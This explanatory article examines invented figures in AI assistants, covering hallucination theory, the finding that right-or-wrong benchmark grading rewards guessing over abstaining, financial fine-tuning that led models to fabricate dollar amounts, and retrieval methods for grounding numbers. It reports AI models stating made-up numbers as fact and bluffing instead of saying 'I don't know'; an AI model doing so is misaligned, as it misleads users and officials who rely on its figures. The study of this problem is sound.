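# Invented figures in AI assistants: grounding numbers in records and saying when the data do not answer

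## What counts as an invented figure

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude often give numbers in their answers, including populations, prices, dates and growth rates. Some of these numbers come from documents that anyone can look up, but assistants state others in the same tone with no document to support them. People who work on the problem want assistants to take their numbers from records and to tell users when the records don't contain the answer.

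Here, a *figure* is a number that someone states as a fact about the world, such as a count, rate, price or date. A *record* is a stored document, table or database entry that a reader can look up to check a figure. An *invented figure* is one that an assistant states as fact without support from any text in its input or any record it can point to. Calling a figure invented does not imply that the assistant intended to deceive.

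### Where a model's numbers come from

An AI assistant runs on a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large collection of text and adjusts its internal values until its probabilities fit the patterns in that text. In post-training, developers adjust it further so that it answers questions and follows instructions. The model produces a reply one small piece at a time, each likely to follow the text so far.

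An AI assistant generates digits the same way it generates words. If a user asks for the height of a famous mountain, the assistant will probably give the right digits, because they followed the mountain's name in many of the texts it was trained on. For an obscure hill, it may well produce a number that is about the right size for a hill.

The other place a number can come from is the model's input, which is everything the model has been given when it starts to answer, such as the user's question, a pasted spreadsheet, a web page fetched by a search tool, or the output of a calculator. A person can open the source of a number copied from the input, but can't do this for a number from training, even when it is right, because the model's internal values don't record which text shaped them.

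When the reporter for Hindustan Times' *Hallucination in machines* asked Gemini why it makes things up, it replied in part, "I don't 'retrieve' facts like a database; I predict text". A chatbot's account of itself is also generated text, so it is weak evidence on its own, but this one agrees with how researchers describe the process. Gemini also gave the example of being asked for the address of an old news article, where it might produce a link with the right domain and date format that leads to no page. An invented figure can likewise have the right unit and a believable size.

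### Hallucination, grounding and abstention

Researchers call false output of this sort *hallucination*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the word for plausible falsehoods and note that it has little to do with human hallucination. Their first example is a figure. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Anyone who saw all three answers would know that at least two were wrong, but a user who asks once has no reason to doubt the date.

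The research literature often splits hallucinations into two kinds. An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the user's prompt. Kalai and colleagues illustrate it by asking how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. In ten trials DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, and other companies' models did no better, with answers as high as 6 and 7. An *extrinsic* hallucination contradicts the training data or the outside world, as the birthdays did. The distinction matters for checking, because a reader can catch the miscounted letters from the conversation alone but has to find a document to check a birthday.

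Kalai and colleagues mention a rival definition, under which a hallucination is any output that is not *grounded* in the training data or the prompt. Grounding a statement means basing it on something that supports it. For figures, it makes sense to also require a record that a reader can look up, since a ChatGPT user can't search its training data for a number.

*Abstention* means declining to give the requested answer and saying that it is unknown or unsupported. The birthday prompt gave the model the option to abstain, but it produced a date anyway. Kalai and colleagues treat "I don't know" as a valid answer, but they point out that a model that gave that reply to everything would never make an error. So a good assistant must not only make few errors but also answer the questions that the records settle.

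### Grounded and true

A grounded figure can still be wrong if the record behind it is wrong. A 2026 experiment by Metehan Yesilyurt, who researches visibility in AI answers at the company Peec AI, shows how easily this happens. KIberblick's *Erfundene Zahlen, und ChatGPT zitierte sie* (2026), a German account of the experiment, reports that in March he bought a new web domain, named the site StateGlobe, and gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 lists of countries and topics with two sentences of instruction. Within a day he had about 50,000 pages of statistics on marketing, social media and online trade in 200 countries. The project cost roughly $50, and nobody checked any of the numbers.

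By Yesilyurt's measurements, the program that ChatGPT uses to read web pages while it answers then fetched pages from the site about 72,000 times in 30 days. If an answer repeated one of those statistics correctly and linked to the page, it was a grounded answer. A reader who followed the link would find the number there, exactly as the assistant gave it, and would still have learned nothing about the world. (Some of the numbers may even be right, since GPT-4.1's training text presumably included plenty of real statistics. Nobody knows which ones.)

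A figure can also be true even if the model had no basis for it. Kalai and colleagues count 364 wrong birthdays for every right one, so a model that produced a random date for each of 1,000 strangers would be right about three times. Those three answers are still invented figures, because no one relying on the model can tell them from the other 997, even though they wouldn't count as hallucinations under a definition that requires falsehood.

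Kalai and colleagues' proof covers both definitions of hallucination only because it assumes training data without errors. Under that assumption, a false statement can't be grounded in the data, so it counts as a hallucination under both definitions. They acknowledge that real collections of text contain errors and half-truths. An assistant that can also search the web will encounter sites like StateGlobe.

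A person or a program can check whether a figure is grounded by comparing the answer with the record. Finding out whether the figure is true requires someone to ask who counted, when, and by what method. An assistant's figures can match the record every time and still be false if the record itself is wrong.

### Five ways a figure can lack support

The whole statement needs support, not only the number in it. Suppose the annual report of a made-up museum gives 48,210 visitors for 2025 and 44,900 for 2024. The statement "The museum had 48,210 visitors in 2025" ties the number to a thing counted, a place and a period, and a statement like this can be wrong about any of the three.

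- No record exists. The museum kept no count before 2010, and the assistant says that it had 31,400 visitors in 2008.
- The assistant miscopied the record. The report prints 48,210 and the answer gives 42,810.
- The figure belongs to another entity, period or definition. The answer gives 44,900 for 2025, which is the 2024 count, or it gives the number of tickets sold, which leaves out everyone who came in free.
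- The assistant derived the figure wrongly. Attendance rose by 3,310, or 7.4% of the 2024 count, but the answer gives 6.9% because the calculation divided by the 2025 count.
- The figure is out of date. The museum has since corrected its 2025 count to 47,650, and the answer still gives 48,210.

There is no report to find for the 2008 visitors. In the other four cases, the assistant can give a working link to a real report, so a user who checks only that the source is genuine will miss the error. The third kind is probably the hardest to spot, because the number is printed in the report and a quick search of the page will find it.

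The out-of-date count is a borderline case. The museum did publish 48,210, so the statement "the museum first reported 48,210 visitors" is fully supported, but presenting that number as the current count is not. Quite a few unsupported figures could be fixed by adding a date or a definition without changing the number.

### Why figures need more care than most claims

Readers take exact digits as a sign that someone counted, because people who write "48,210" usually have, while people who are estimating usually write "about 50,000". This is an inference from how people ordinarily use numbers, not an experimental result, but it would explain why invented figures are so persuasive, since a language model can produce an exact number as easily as a vague one. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students bluffing in an exam, who write "September 30" when the honest answer would have been "sometime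 in autumn".

Readers also can't see a wrong digit the way they can see a misspelled word, because 42,810 looks as plausible as 48,210. Invented references are easier to catch, since anyone can search for the title and find no such work. This may partly explain why so many of the documented embarrassments concern references. iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* describes several. South Africa withdrew a draft national AI policy after a civil rights group found that at least six of its 67 sources did not exist. Researchers who checked a report by the European Union's cybersecurity agency found that 26 of its 492 footnotes were incorrect. In the best-known case, Deloitte confirmed that generative AI had led to errors in the footnotes and reference list of a report for the Australian government. Such errors can be counted because a bibliography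 can be checked line by line, whereas a report's statistics are rarely presented in a form that allows this.

Readers can sometimes spot a false figure because it is impossible. One of a series of curriculum papers from Education Scotland, the national school improvement agency, put the number of pupils who had studied Higher PE at more than 200,000. That same summer, fewer than 150,000 pupils sat National 5, Higher and Advanced Higher qualifications combined, according to Head Topics' *Education Scotland AI Fabricated Sources Curriculum Error*. Whether AI produced the number is in dispute. Brodie Runciman, the Edinburgh lecturer who reviewed the papers, also found about 20 references that appeared to be fabricated, and believes AI generated the content. The agency says it used AI only for editing and that the tool did not cause the errors, according to Head Topics' *Education Scotland AI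 Errors Spark Curriculum Reform Crisis*. The figure stood out only because it was impossibly large, and a reader would have needed the exam statistics to judge a figure of 20,000.

Repetition can also make an invented figure look credible, because people tend to copy numbers without their sources. Seven months after StateGlobe went up, Yesilyurt found its statistics in an academic paper, in the investment research of a Qatari financial group and in an Indian business publication. He calls this "citation laundering". A model picks up a number, somebody copies it from the answer into a report, and others cite the report, so the number looks more respectable at each step. KIberblick is right to be careful with this account. Peec AI earns its money from companies that want to appear in AI answers, the measurements come from Yesilyurt's own tools, and he names neither the paper nor the financial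 group. The path he describes is believable, but outsiders can't yet retrace it.

### The Kingsland water fees

Tom's Hardware's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* is the most detailed account of a figure that went from a chatbot into an official decision. It relays an investigation by the publication Transformer, which drew on 1,974 chat logs of Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, a city of 20,000 people.

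In October 2025 Spell asked ChatGPT, in one sentence, for an ordinance on water backflow, which is water flowing backward through the pipes into the public supply. ChatGPT wrote one and offered a fully formatted version. Spell replied "yes" 40 seconds later, and also accepted a fee resolution and an implementation guide. Two weeks after that, the city council approved the package almost verbatim.

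The fees included $50 for an inspection and $25 a year to register each device. When Transformer asked the city's water superintendent, Brian Gaddy, about them, he said he had read the ordinance before it went to the council. He did not recognise the $50 fee, and he said the $25 fee was a mistake because it was supposed to be a one-time charge. Spell maintained that "every single ordinance does get human review".

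The $25 fee has the wrong period. The superintendent objected to the word "annual", which over ten years turns a $25 charge into $250. The $50 fee is harder to classify because Tom's Hardware doesn't give its origin. The model could have produced it as a typical amount from patterns in other towns' ordinances, or Spell could have supplied it in an earlier chat. It seems most likely that the model invented the fee, given that the prompt was one sentence long and the superintendent had never heard of the fee, but nobody has shown this.

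Spell's data center ordinance, which the council passed in March 2026, is a useful comparison because some of its figures can be traced. Its noise limits of 65 decibels by day and 55 at night came from a draft by DeKalb County, also in Georgia, that Spell had fed to ChatGPT. The limits were therefore based on a record, though it was another government's. The ordinance also named a Heavy Industrial zoning district that Kingsland's code reportedly does not contain. The council rescinded the ordinance in May, after it emerged that there had been no public hearing.

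Unlike a visitor count, a fee can be set by a vote. If a council approves a $50 fee, the fee is $50, wherever the number came from. An assistant that later looked up Kingsland's inspection charge would find the amount in the city's ordinance and could cite it correctly.

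## Why a model supplies a number it does not have

An assistant with no record of a museum's 2008 visitor count could say so, but models often give a number instead. Kalai and colleagues offer the fullest explanation. They argue that pretraining produces a model that will sometimes generate false statements even if every text it learned from was true, and that the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the revised version published in *Nature* in April, keeps both claims and adds experiments.

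### Writing is harder than judging

The first claim starts from a task that is easier than writing: sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Computer scientists call this binary classification, and they have studied for decades when a program can learn to do it. Anyone can turn a language model into a sorter by accepting the statements whose probability is above a cut-off and rejecting the rest. Kalai and colleagues prove that if this sorter makes many mistakes, the model must also write many false statements.

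Let V be the set of valid statements, which includes "I don't know", and let E be the set of plausible but false ones. |V| and |E| are the number of statements in each. The error rate, err, is the probability that the model produces something from E. To test the sorter, take half the statements from the source of the training text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors, and pick the other half at random from E. The cut-off is 1/|E|. The share of statements that the sorter gets wrong is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". The theorem is:

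err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all the statements above the cut-off and the total probability that those statements have in the source of the training text.

The proof covers the sorter's two possible mistakes. The first is accepting a false statement, which happens only if the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. Each false statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the sorting test, so each one accepted adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The second mistake is rejecting a true statement because the model gives it too little probability. A calibrated model puts as much total probability below the cut-off as the real text does. True statements can account for only a little of that probability, because there are at most |V| of them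 with at most 1/|E| each, so the rest must go to false statements.

Suppose a source of text gives the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often, and a model trains on a sample that includes 800 of them. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.3%. A calibrated model assigns 80% of its probability to the 800 birthdays it has seen and spreads the other 20% evenly over every possible date for the remaining 200 people. Each statement about those 200 people falls just below the cut-off, so the sorter rejects them all, including the 200 true ones, which make up 10% of the test. Doubling 10% and subtracting 0.3% gives a minimum error rate of 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%, because one guess in 365 is right by luck.

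The result is informative only if δ is small. Pretraining penalises a model for giving low probability to real text. Kalai and colleagues show that if δ were large, the model could reduce this penalty just by scaling the probabilities above the cut-off up or down. Training should therefore remove most of the miscalibration. In OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which they reprint, the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers.

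### Facts that appear once

The theorem doesn't identify which facts a model will get wrong. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues tie the error rate to the *singleton rate*, the share of training examples whose fact appears only once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, they expect a base model (one that has only been pretrained) to be wrong on at least about 20% of birthdays. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proved an earlier version that didn't include user questions or the option of saying "I don't know".

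The reasoning goes back to an estimate by Alan Turing. If many items in a random sample appear only once, there are probably many more that haven't appeared at all. Turing estimated the chance that the next item will be new as the share of the sample made up of items seen only once. In the example above, it would take about 1,609 random draws to reach 800 of the 1,000 people, and about 322 people would come up exactly once. Dividing 322 by 1,609 gives 20%, which is also the chance that the next draw will be one of the 200 missing people.

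The phrase "20% of birthday facts" is easy to misread because the formal definition divides by the number of training examples, including repeats. The 322 people account for 40% of the 800 different birthdays in the sample, so anyone who divided by 800 instead would predict twice as many errors.

The full bound also subtracts three terms from the singleton rate, and holds with at least 99% probability:

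err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to a question, or the smallest such number if questions differ. For birthdays, |E_c| is 364. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum is about 8% for a million examples and about 18% for 100 million. The simple version of the rule is therefore a good guide only for very large collections of text. Kalai and colleagues say that a later experimental study by Miao and Kearns largely supports the relationship between errors, singletons and calibration.

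Models rarely get country capitals wrong, because capitals appear many times in the training text. They are more likely to get a small town's inspection fee wrong. Kalai and colleagues name town meeting notes as a place where facts are likely to appear only once, and the fees in the Kingsland ordinance are facts of this kind.

Questions about figures also have far more possible wrong answers than most factual questions. A guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time, but a five-digit visitor count has 89,999 wrong values. Models don't guess at random, so a guess may well be close to the true count, but it will almost never match it.

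Rarity can't explain every error. Few academic references should appear only once in the training data, since authors list their work in many places, yet models often get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues suspect that a neural network stores titles less well than a database. They also attribute miscounted letters to poor representation. DeepSeek-V3 processes "DEEPSEEK" as four chunks (D, EEP, SEE and K), which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled out the word and counted correctly. A model can therefore miscount the items in a record even when given the whole record.

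### Whether invention is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues argue that it would be easy to build a model that never hallucinates, although several writers have concluded that hallucination is unavoidable. The model would answer from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and say "I don't know" to everything else. It could give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it would never invent a birthday. By their theorem such a model must be badly calibrated, but calibration comes from pretraining, and developers can train a model away from it afterwards.

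This example counters the claim that hallucination is logically inevitable. It's less useful to anyone who wants a general assistant, because the database model can answer only a fixed set of questions and some sums. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. A developer can reduce invented figures by accepting more refusals, but the example doesn't show how many refusals a useful assistant would need.

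### Why grading rewards a guess

Developers compare models on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. A guess at an unknown birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while abstaining has none. Kalai and colleagues show that under right-or-wrong grading, some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. The proof is trivial, as they say themselves, and their case depends on how many benchmarks are graded this way.

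To find out, they looked at ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards, the public rankings of models, as these stood in mid-2025.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Scoring | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level questions | Multiple choice | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning across subjects | Multiple choice | None |
| IFEval | Following instructions | Automatic checks | None |
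| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Match with the reference answer | None |
| WildBench | Real users' requests | Ten-point scale, graded by a model | Partial |
| BBH | 23 difficult reasoning tasks | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MATH (level 5) | Competition mathematics | Match with the reference answer | None |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | Multiple choice | None |
| SWE-bench | Fixing software faults | Pass or fail on software tests | None |
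| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | Multiple choice or match with the reference answer | None |

WildBench is the only exception, and a weak one. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below an invented answer. Humanity's Last Exam also reports how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, but Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could get a perfect result on that measure by answering every question wrong and stating 0% confidence each time.

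The *Nature* version shows how guessing affects the scores of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. Most users who need a reliable date would prefer GPT-5-mini, but a ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers would earn credit and that it should make its best guess, it overtook o4-mini with 21.8% right. Its error rate also rose to 76.7%, so fewer than one in ten of the additional answers was correct.

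The same incentive can lead a developer to reject a safeguard that works. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. GPT-5's share of right answers fell from 49% to 42%, while its share of wrong answers, calculated by subtraction from the published scores, fell from about 44% to 14%. The other three models also made fewer errors and had lower accuracy. The experiment also suggests that models often guess when there are signs that the answer is unreliable, since a second attempt exposed many of the errors.

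Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a store of records and adds what it finds to the model's input, reduces hallucinations but doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues note that when the search finds nothing useful, a guess still scores better than an abstention under right-or-wrong grading. Search also doesn't prevent miscalculations, and some questions have no findable answer, such as the birthday of someone who has never made it public.

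They propose keeping the popular benchmarks but stating in each question the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can abstain when its chance of being right is too low.

### What the theory leaves out

Co-author Santosh Vempala described the work in a talk as "entirely theoretical". That was a fair description of the 2025 paper, and it still fits the first claim, which is about base models rather than the post-trained assistants people use. The version with user questions also assumes that the training data contain model dialogues with the same mix of questions that users will ask. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, but they expect more errors where it fails.

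The simplifications matter especially for figures. In the theory, each response is right, wrong or an abstention, so a visitor count that is off by ten is as wrong as one off by a factor of ten. The theory also can't handle context that the prompt leaves out. Kalai and colleagues give the example of someone who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. The same problem arises when a user asks about "visitors" and the assistant answers with ticket sales.

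Another problem is how to define a fact. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper that builds on Kalai and Vempala's 2024 framework, points out that the framework defines truth only by what the source of the training text contains. If that source is Wikipedia, the framework counts a correct figure missing from Wikipedia as a hallucination and Wikipedia's mistakes as facts. The later theory separates valid statements from errors at the outset, but it avoids counting mistakes in the source as facts only by assuming that the training text has no errors.

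The argument that grading rewards guessing is stronger than the evidence that grading causes hallucination to persist. Kalai and colleagues haven't trained two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and compared how often they invent answers. OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini, which declined 63% of SimpleQA questions, even though the leaderboards gave it no credit for declining. Grading probably makes the problem worse, but developers can evidently resist that incentive when they want to.

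### A lean toward small digits

The theory treats a figure like any other fact, but Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, looked for a cause specific to digits. In many collections of real-world numbers, small first digits are more common than large ones. Benford's law describes this pattern by giving the probability that a number starts with digit d as log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. Shao and colleagues found a similar skew in a 22.4-terabyte collection of text used to train open models.

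To find out whether models pick up the skew, they wrote seven sets of over 1,000 mathematics problems each and balanced the correct answers so that each digit from 0 to 9 appeared equally often. An unbiased model would then use each digit about 10% of the time. They tested six openly available models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and report that the models consistently produced too many small digits. In Mistral-7B's answers, the digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the total, while 8 and 9 were scarce. The skew was stronger where an answer first went wrong, and Mistral-7B's digits there closely followed Benford's law.

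In one example, Shao and colleagues asked a Llama model to double the last number in a list that ended with 2.95, 1.81 and 8.26. The model doubled 1.81 instead of 8.26, but it used the correct number when the list ended in 1.05. The researchers traced the bias mainly to a small group of units in the model's later layers. Disabling those units corrected only some of the wrong answers, but this is still better evidence of a cause than the matching patterns alone.

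All of these problems have answers that a model can work out, so the study doesn't show that the same bias shapes invented populations or prices. If it does, checking the digits won't help much to catch invented figures, because real populations and prices also lean toward small digits. The shift from 10% to 12% is also modest. Digit bias could affect which wrong number a model produces, but it can't explain why the model produces a number instead of declining.

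### Financial training and fabricated amounts

Li and Liu (2026) studied that choice more directly in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*. They started with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model already trained to follow instructions. (They call it "Base", but it isn't a base model in Kalai and colleagues' sense.) They then fine-tuned it, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. One version learned from about 1,000 examples of financial writing. A second also learned from 500 financial questions and answers and 2,000 calculation exercises.

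Each model summarised the same 240 financial texts. Of these, 160 were synthetic and 80 were excerpts from 10-K filings, the annual reports that US companies file with the regulator. Half of the texts contained amounts such as revenue in dollars. The other half contained no absolute quantities, though some had percentages, so the model must have invented any sum of money in its summaries of those texts.

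For the 120 texts without amounts, the detection program flagged a currency value in one of the original model's summaries (0.8%). The rate was 96.7% for the model trained on financial writing and 90.0% for the one that also had calculation training. One excerpt included a company's 142% growth in data centre revenue but no dollar figures. The original model repeated the 142%. The model trained on financial writing reported revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13% and operating cash flow of USD 1,038 million, none of which was in the text.

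The same amounts recurred in summaries of unrelated texts. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of the first fine-tuned model's outputs, and "USD 1011 million" in half of the second's. Li and Liu call this template injection. According to them, the models had learned that a financial summary contains revenue, cash flow and growth, and filled in standard values when the text had none. Seven of the eight recurring invented dollar amounts they list begin with 1. That fits the skew that Shao and colleagues found in a closely related model, although the amounts may just reflect the training examples.

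Li and Liu's overall rates, which cover all 240 texts, need more caution. Their tables give 82.5% for the first fine-tuned model and 90.8% for the second, but the abstract gives 98% for the second. They also warn that their program made false detections. It flagged 35% of the original model's summaries of real filings that contained amounts, but when they checked these by hand, the model had copied the amounts correctly and the program had only reacted to the currency format. The texts without amounts largely avoid this problem, because there were no amounts to copy.

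This matters for the paper's most surprising claim, that calculation training makes a model invent more. On the texts without amounts, the model with calculation training did slightly better than the other fine-tuned model. The increase comes entirely from texts that contained amounts, where its rate was 91.7%, against 69.2% for the other. The false detections occurred only in real filings, and the gap is widest on the synthetic texts, where the program flagged none of the original model's summaries, so the effect may well be real. But it is less certain than the basic finding that financial fine-tuning led the models to fabricate amounts.

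Li and Liu's results make it hard to blame poor arithmetic for the invented amounts. The original model got none of a separate set of 50 financial calculations right, even with a 1% margin, yet it almost never invented an amount when the text gave none. A version trained only on calculation got 32% within that margin. Li and Liu tested one small model on one task, and larger models may behave differently.

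## Finding the record that could answer the question

To find the right record to copy a figure from, an assistant first has to work out which figure the user wants. "How many visitors did the museum have?" could refer to several figures, and the assistant has to settle five parts of the question to narrow them down to one.

| Part | What it settles | Two readings for the museum |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Who or what the figure describes | The main building alone, or with its annex |
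| Measure | What someone counted | People who came in, or tickets sold |
| Period | When they counted it | Calendar year 2025, or the financial year ending in March 2025 |
| Unit | What a value of 1 stands for | One visit, or a thousand visits |
| Definition | What the count includes | With school groups, or without them |

A restated question might be "How many visits, including school groups, did the main building receive from January to December 2025?" The museum's annual report gives the figure as 48,210. If the user meant tickets sold, the answer might be 31,640. Both figures are correct, and either could answer the original question.

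Real requests can be much vaguer. In *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT*, a presentation from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Tebrake (2025) considered a request for "some economic growth and inflation indicators" for the G7 countries. He listed eleven measures it might mean, including two versions of the US consumer price index, and twenty places to look for them. In another example, a chatbot gave a debt figure of 117.1. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* for October 2024 had 123.256 for gross debt and 97.594 for net debt, so the chatbot was wrong under either definition. An assistant that copied perfectly would still have had to choose between these two figures, which are more than 25 points apart.

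An assistant can often fill in the missing parts of a question from earlier in the conversation. Otherwise, it can ask the user, or choose an interpretation and state it in the answer.

### Three ways to reach a record

Once the question is clear, the assistant can search documents for figures published in a report, a web page or a set of rules, such as an inspection fee in a town's ordinance. For totals and comparisons that don't appear in any document, it can query a database. For official figures such as populations and growth rates, it can call a statistical service. This is a database that an agency opens to outside programs through an *API*, an interface that accepts requests in a fixed format and returns data.

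Some figures are recorded in more than one place. The museum's 2025 attendance count might appear in its annual report, its own database and a national dataset on culture. The report is probably the easiest to cite, but the database is more likely to have the latest correction.

### Searching documents

Most assistants that search a collection of documents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which has four steps.

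1. Splitting. A program cuts each document into passages, often a few hundred words long.
2. Indexing. A second model converts each passage into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The system stores each list with its passage.
3. Ranking. When a question arrives, the system converts it in the same way and ranks the passages by how close their lists are to the question's. Many systems also look for shared words, which helps with names and codes.
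4. Inserting. The system puts the top few passages into the model's input along with the question, and the model writes an answer.

The ranking measures how closely each passage resembles the question. The museum kept no visitor count in 2008, but a search for one will still return the closest passages, so a person or a program has to judge whether they contain the answer.

Splitting can also damage tables. Suppose the museum's annual report includes this one:

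| Year | Visitors | Tickets sold | Income (£ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 41,300* | 28,950 | 498 |
| 2024 | 44,900 | 30,120 | 561 |
| 2025 | 48,210 | 31,640 | 612 |

*The museum was closed in January and February.

If the program cuts the table after the 2023 row, the second passage contains "2025, 48,210, 31,640, 612" with no headings. Nothing in that passage shows which number counts visitors, and a model may report the income as £612 instead of £612,000. The footnote is also in the second passage, away from the 2023 count it explains, so a model that receives only the first passage could present 41,300 as the count for a full year. The second passage may not reach the model, because it lacks the word "visitors" and a paragraph about visitor parking could rank above it. Developers can reduce these problems by keeping tables whole, or by repeating the title, headings, units and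 notes in every piece.

Giving an assistant the right document isn't enough either. Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026), in *StatGPT*, an IMF paper, tested ChatGPT on a basic request. Conversable Economist's *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics* (2026) reports that they asked it for the G7 countries' growth rates from 2018 to 2025, taken from the latest *World Economic Outlook*. ChatGPT was right 34% of the time when they repeated the prompt ten times in one conversation, and 17% of the time in ten separate conversations. When they loaded the publication itself, accuracy fell to 14%. (These percentages presumably count individual growth rates, since 34% of ten tables isn't a whole number.)

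The version with the publication loaded had only five runs, so the drop from 17% to 14% may mean little. It's more striking that accuracy stayed so low with the publication available. We can't tell from the percentages whether ChatGPT failed to find the right table or misread it.

### Querying a database

To query a database, an assistant usually writes a request in SQL, the standard language for this purpose. The developer gives the model a description of the tables and their columns. The model turns the user's question into a query, the database runs it, and the model puts the result into a sentence. For the museum's 2025 attendance, the query might be:

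`SELECT SUM(visitors) FROM attendance WHERE year = 2025;`

If the model misspells a column name, the database returns an error and the model can try again. But a valid query that calculates the wrong thing produces no error. Suppose the attendance table has a row for each month and another for the year's total. The query above adds up all the rows and returns 96,420, double the true count. Or suppose the table has one row per day, and the model links it to a list of exhibitions. A day with two exhibitions then appears twice, so the query counts its visitors twice.

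A query can also return a number when the data are missing. If the database has one row per visit and its records start in 2010, counting the rows for 2008 returns 0. An assistant that reported "the museum had no visitors in 2008" would be mistaking missing records for an absence of visitors.

OXD Labs' *The questions we didn't build a screen for* describes an experiment with real Canadian government data. The experimenters, who build data systems for governments, wrote 12 questions that involved totalling, grouping or comparing funding. The governments' public search pages could answer only one. Alberta's grants page, for example, lists 625 payments to Alberta Health Services in 2024–2025, ten to a page, but doesn't show their total, which is $16.56 billion. A database query can add up those rows instantly, but simple addition isn't always right. When the experimenters totalled federal agreements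 in the most straightforward way, the result was wrong by roughly $300 billion.

The SQL is often the best evidence of what a total means, because someone who knows the data can see from it which rows were summed. If there is a published total, comparing the result with it is another good check.

### Calling a statistical service

StatGPT, the IMF system described in the paper of the same name, uses a language model to write a structured request to an official statistical agency's API. The agency's database then supplies the number. Tebrake and colleagues say this retrieves the exact published figure "every time".

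That claim is believable for the retrieval itself, since a database returns the figures stored in it. But the model still has to choose the series, and a valid request for net debt doesn't help someone who wanted gross debt. Tebrake and colleagues also call for better *metadata*, the descriptions attached to each series, so that systems can query and interpret the data correctly. They suggest that, until systems like StatGPT are common, users guide a chatbot through several prompts, from the general subject to a specific dataset and then to the data inside it.

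### DataGemma and Data Commons

Google tried this approach earlier with Data Commons, a free collection that puts public statistics from many agencies into a common format. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2024), Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues connected it to Gemma, Google's family of openly available models. Google released the resulting models as DataGemma. At the time, Data Commons had more than 250 billion data points, but its coverage was much thinner outside the United States.

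In the researchers' first design, retrieval interleaved generation (RIG), the model adds a short question in plain English next to each statistic in its answer. They trained it on about 400 answers that a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had marked up this way and they had corrected by hand. They chose plain English over SQL because it is shorter and because Data Commons has millions of variables, too many for a model to learn.

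A separate program then breaks the model's question into a variable (such as the unemployment rate), a place, and attributes such as a ranking or comparison. It uses embeddings to find the closest variable, matches the place by name, and fits the parts into a template such as "How many XX in YY". Data Commons returns a value, and the system shows it beside the model's own number as a fact check.

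In the second design, a version of RAG, a fine-tuned model turns the user's question into a list of simpler ones, such as "What is the per country life expectancy?" Data Commons returns a table for each, and Gemini 1.5 Pro writes the answer from the tables. Gemini's input averaged 38,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), and the longest reached 348,000. Inputs that long may affect how often a model invents figures.

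The researchers tested both designs on 101 questions they had written, 96 of which involved public statistics.

| Result | Smaller fine-tuned model | Larger fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| RIG: the Data Commons figure was correct | 57.7% of 366 | 58.8% of 114 |
| RIG: the model's own figure was correct | 4.9% of 366 | 16.7% of 114 |
| RAG: the figure in the answer was accurate | 98.6% of 210 | 98.9% of 190 |
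| RAG: the answer used figures from Data Commons | 24 of 101 questions | 29 of 101 questions |

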